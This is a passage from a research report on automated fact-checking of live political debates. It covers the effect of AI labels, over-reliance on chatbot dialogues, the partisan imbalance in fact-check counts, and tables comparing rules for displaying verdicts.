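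The effect also did not depend on trusting AI. When Costello and colleagues combined this experiment with two earlier ones, people with fairly low trust in AI still moved by 10.7 points. Republicans moved an estimated 4.5 points less than Democrats, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The result fits the labelling experiments, where an AI label usually changed a correction's effect very little. However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on whole articles in Britain and found that they lowered perceived accuracy, so a broadcaster should expect some viewers to judge the software's corrections less accurate.

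Conversations may have a further disadvantage if people come to rely on them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news pictures and headlines were real. Accuracy rose by 21% on average while people were using the AI, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. Boredom may explain part of the fall, and the task often involved spotting AI-generated images, a different skill from judging a politician's statistics.

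Viewers can't question a chatbot and follow a debate at the same time. The sensible arrangement is probably to show a single message on the screen and offer a chatbot on the broadcaster's website for anyone who wants to argue afterwards, though nobody has tested the two together.

### When one candidate makes more false statements

The fact-checks of the June 2024 debate all corrected Donald Trump more often than Joe Biden, but the totals ABC News reported varied widely.

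| Fact-checker and category | Trump | Biden | Trump's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, corrected | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| CNN, false | At least 30 | At least 9 | About 77% |
| PolitiFact, false or "pants on fire" | 16 | 3 | 84% |
| New York Times, false | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| New York Times, false, misleading or lacking context or evidence | 41 | 11 | 79% |

The two New York Times rows come from the same fact-check. A service that showed only the "false" verdicts would have corrected Trump 20 times and never corrected Biden. If it had also shown the milder verdicts, it would have corrected both. The cut-off for showing a verdict can therefore change how partisan a service looks, even when the verdicts stay the same.

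A party can also receive more corrections because fact-checkers check more of its statements. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, counted PolitiFact's articles from January 2009 to January 2013. PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats, and rated 69% and 56% of them, respectively, half true or worse. Republicans therefore received about 2.3 times as many of these ratings, mostly because PolitiFact checked 1.8 times as many of their statements. Their higher share of bad ratings contributed a factor of only 1.2.

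PolitiFact may have checked more Republican statements because more of them looked doubtful. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) also found that the false statements in American fact-checks were more pro-Republican than the true ones. Neither result shows whether the difference comes from the politicians or from the fact-checkers' choices.

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois use game theory to argue that a neutral fact-checker should find equal shares of falsehoods on both sides. In their model, the fact-checker can check only one of two politicians and wants to catch a falsehood. If one politician lied more often, the fact-checker would always choose that politician, who would then have a reason to lie less. This adjustment stops only when both are equally likely to be lying. By this reasoning, PolitiFact's uneven results suggest bias, though they could reflect either a strong bias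 towards Democrats or a mild preference for catching Democrats.

The argument depends on politicians changing what they say to avoid being caught, and on the fact-checker having to choose which of them to check. Software that checks both candidates doesn't have to choose, so an uneven count could simply mean that one candidate said more false things. The developer still decides which sentences are checkable and which verdicts appear on screen, so critics could reasonably ask for evidence that these decisions treat both sides alike.

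To compare the possible rules, suppose candidates A and B each make 30 checkable claims, and 11 of A's and four of B's are false. Suppose also that the software makes no mistakes.

| Rule | Verdicts on A | Verdicts on B | False claims left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: show every false verdict | 11 false | 4 false | 0 |
| Equal numbers of corrections | 4 false | 4 false | 7, all by A |
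| Equal numbers of checks: ten random claims each, all verdicts shown | About 4 false, 6 true | About 1 false, 9 true | About 10 |
| Show every verdict, true or false | 11 false, 19 true | 4 false, 26 true | 0 |

**Proportional checking** corrects every falsehood, but A's supporters may stop trusting the service. In *The fact-checking dilemma*, Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura (2025) showed 5,757 people in Argentina real tweets about COVID-19 case numbers, followed by fact-checks that correctly confirmed or refuted them. The fact-checks improved the fact-checker's reputation but also made the fact-checker seem more ideologically biased. *The sustainability of fact checking in polarized times* reports an Argentine survey with the same number of respondents, in which people saw the fact-checker as biased after it had corrected them. The experiments in Chile described earlier had a similar result.

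People may also worsen the imbalance by sharing corrections selectively. Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura (2022) found in an earlier working paper, *Doubt the Messenger*, that people were more willing to share fact-checks that suited their side. B's supporters would probably post clips of A's 11 corrections, and some of A's supporters would see nothing else from the service.

Correcting both candidates equally often would answer the complaint about counts, but only by leaving seven of A's false claims uncorrected. Viewers would think the candidates were equally accurate. The rule also gives candidates an incentive to lie, because any false claims beyond the opponent's total go uncorrected. None of the experiments tested whether matching the counts makes viewers trust a service more, so that benefit is speculative.

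Giving both candidates the same number of checks is easier to defend, since each gets equal attention and the verdicts can still differ. But it misses most of the false claims, and small samples are noisy. In the example, B has a 12% chance of receiving at least as many "false" verdicts as A, even though A made nearly three times as many false claims.

**Confirming true claims** gives the counts more context, because A's supporters would see 19 favourable verdicts as well as the 11 corrections. Confirmations can also counter the implied truth effect, as the "TRUE" stamps did in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment.

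There are two main objections to confirming claims. Software will sometimes confirm a falsehood, and there may not be enough screen time. Showing 60 verdicts for 15 seconds each would take 15 minutes of a 90-minute debate, which is possible, but a system as sensitive as LiveFC would find several hundred claims. The broadcaster would then have to choose which to confirm, and either side could object to the choice.

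A service should probably apply the same standard of evidence to both candidates, show true verdicts as well as false ones, and accept the resulting counts even if they are unequal. It could publish the standard before the debate and display totals such as "30 claims checked, 19 true". This recommendation is an inference, since no experiment has compared these rules on the same speech. Requiring people from both parties to approve the verdicts would not guarantee equal counts. Community Notes requires that kind of agreement and still flagged Republican posts more often than Democratic ones.

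### The choices compared

In the table, "inference" marks a recommendation that goes beyond what the experiments tested, even in text or recorded video.

| Choice | Likely gain | Likely cost | Strength of evidence | Tested on live speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict with one relevant fact (inference) | More persuasive than a verdict alone | Takes longer to read | Good that facts matter; none for so short a message | No |
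| Plain wording, neither hedged nor emphatic | More belief change | Makes mistakes more persuasive too | One experiment, 304 people | No |
| No verdict when certainty is low (inference) | Fewer wrong corrections | Viewers may take silence as confirmation | Indirect | No |
| Source from the speaker's own side | Supporters may accept the correction more readily | A suitable source may not exist | Moderate; two experiments in text | No |
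| Calm, factual tone | Avoids provoking viewers | None apparent | Moderate; most differences in tone had no effect | No; recorded news stories |
| Message on screen, chatbot afterwards (inference) | Keeps viewers' attention on the speech | Loses tailored replies | Good for one tailored message; none for the combination | No |
| Verdict just after the claim | Better memory of the correction | May help hostile viewers less | Moderate; studies differ | No; text and headlines |
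| AI label | Partisans may judge the correction more evenly | Some people distrust AI | Moderate but mixed | No |
| True verdicts as well as false | Fairer picture of each candidate; less misplaced trust in unchecked claims | Wrong confirmations; screen space | Moderate for headlines | No; a recorded debate tested single verdicts |
| Same standard for both candidates, whatever the counts (inference) | Corrects the most falsehoods | One side may see bias | Good that corrections can look biased; rule untested | No; only polls after moderators' corrections |
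| Equal numbers of corrections (inference) | May look fairer | Leaves falsehoods uncorrected and misrepresents the candidates | None for the gain | No |
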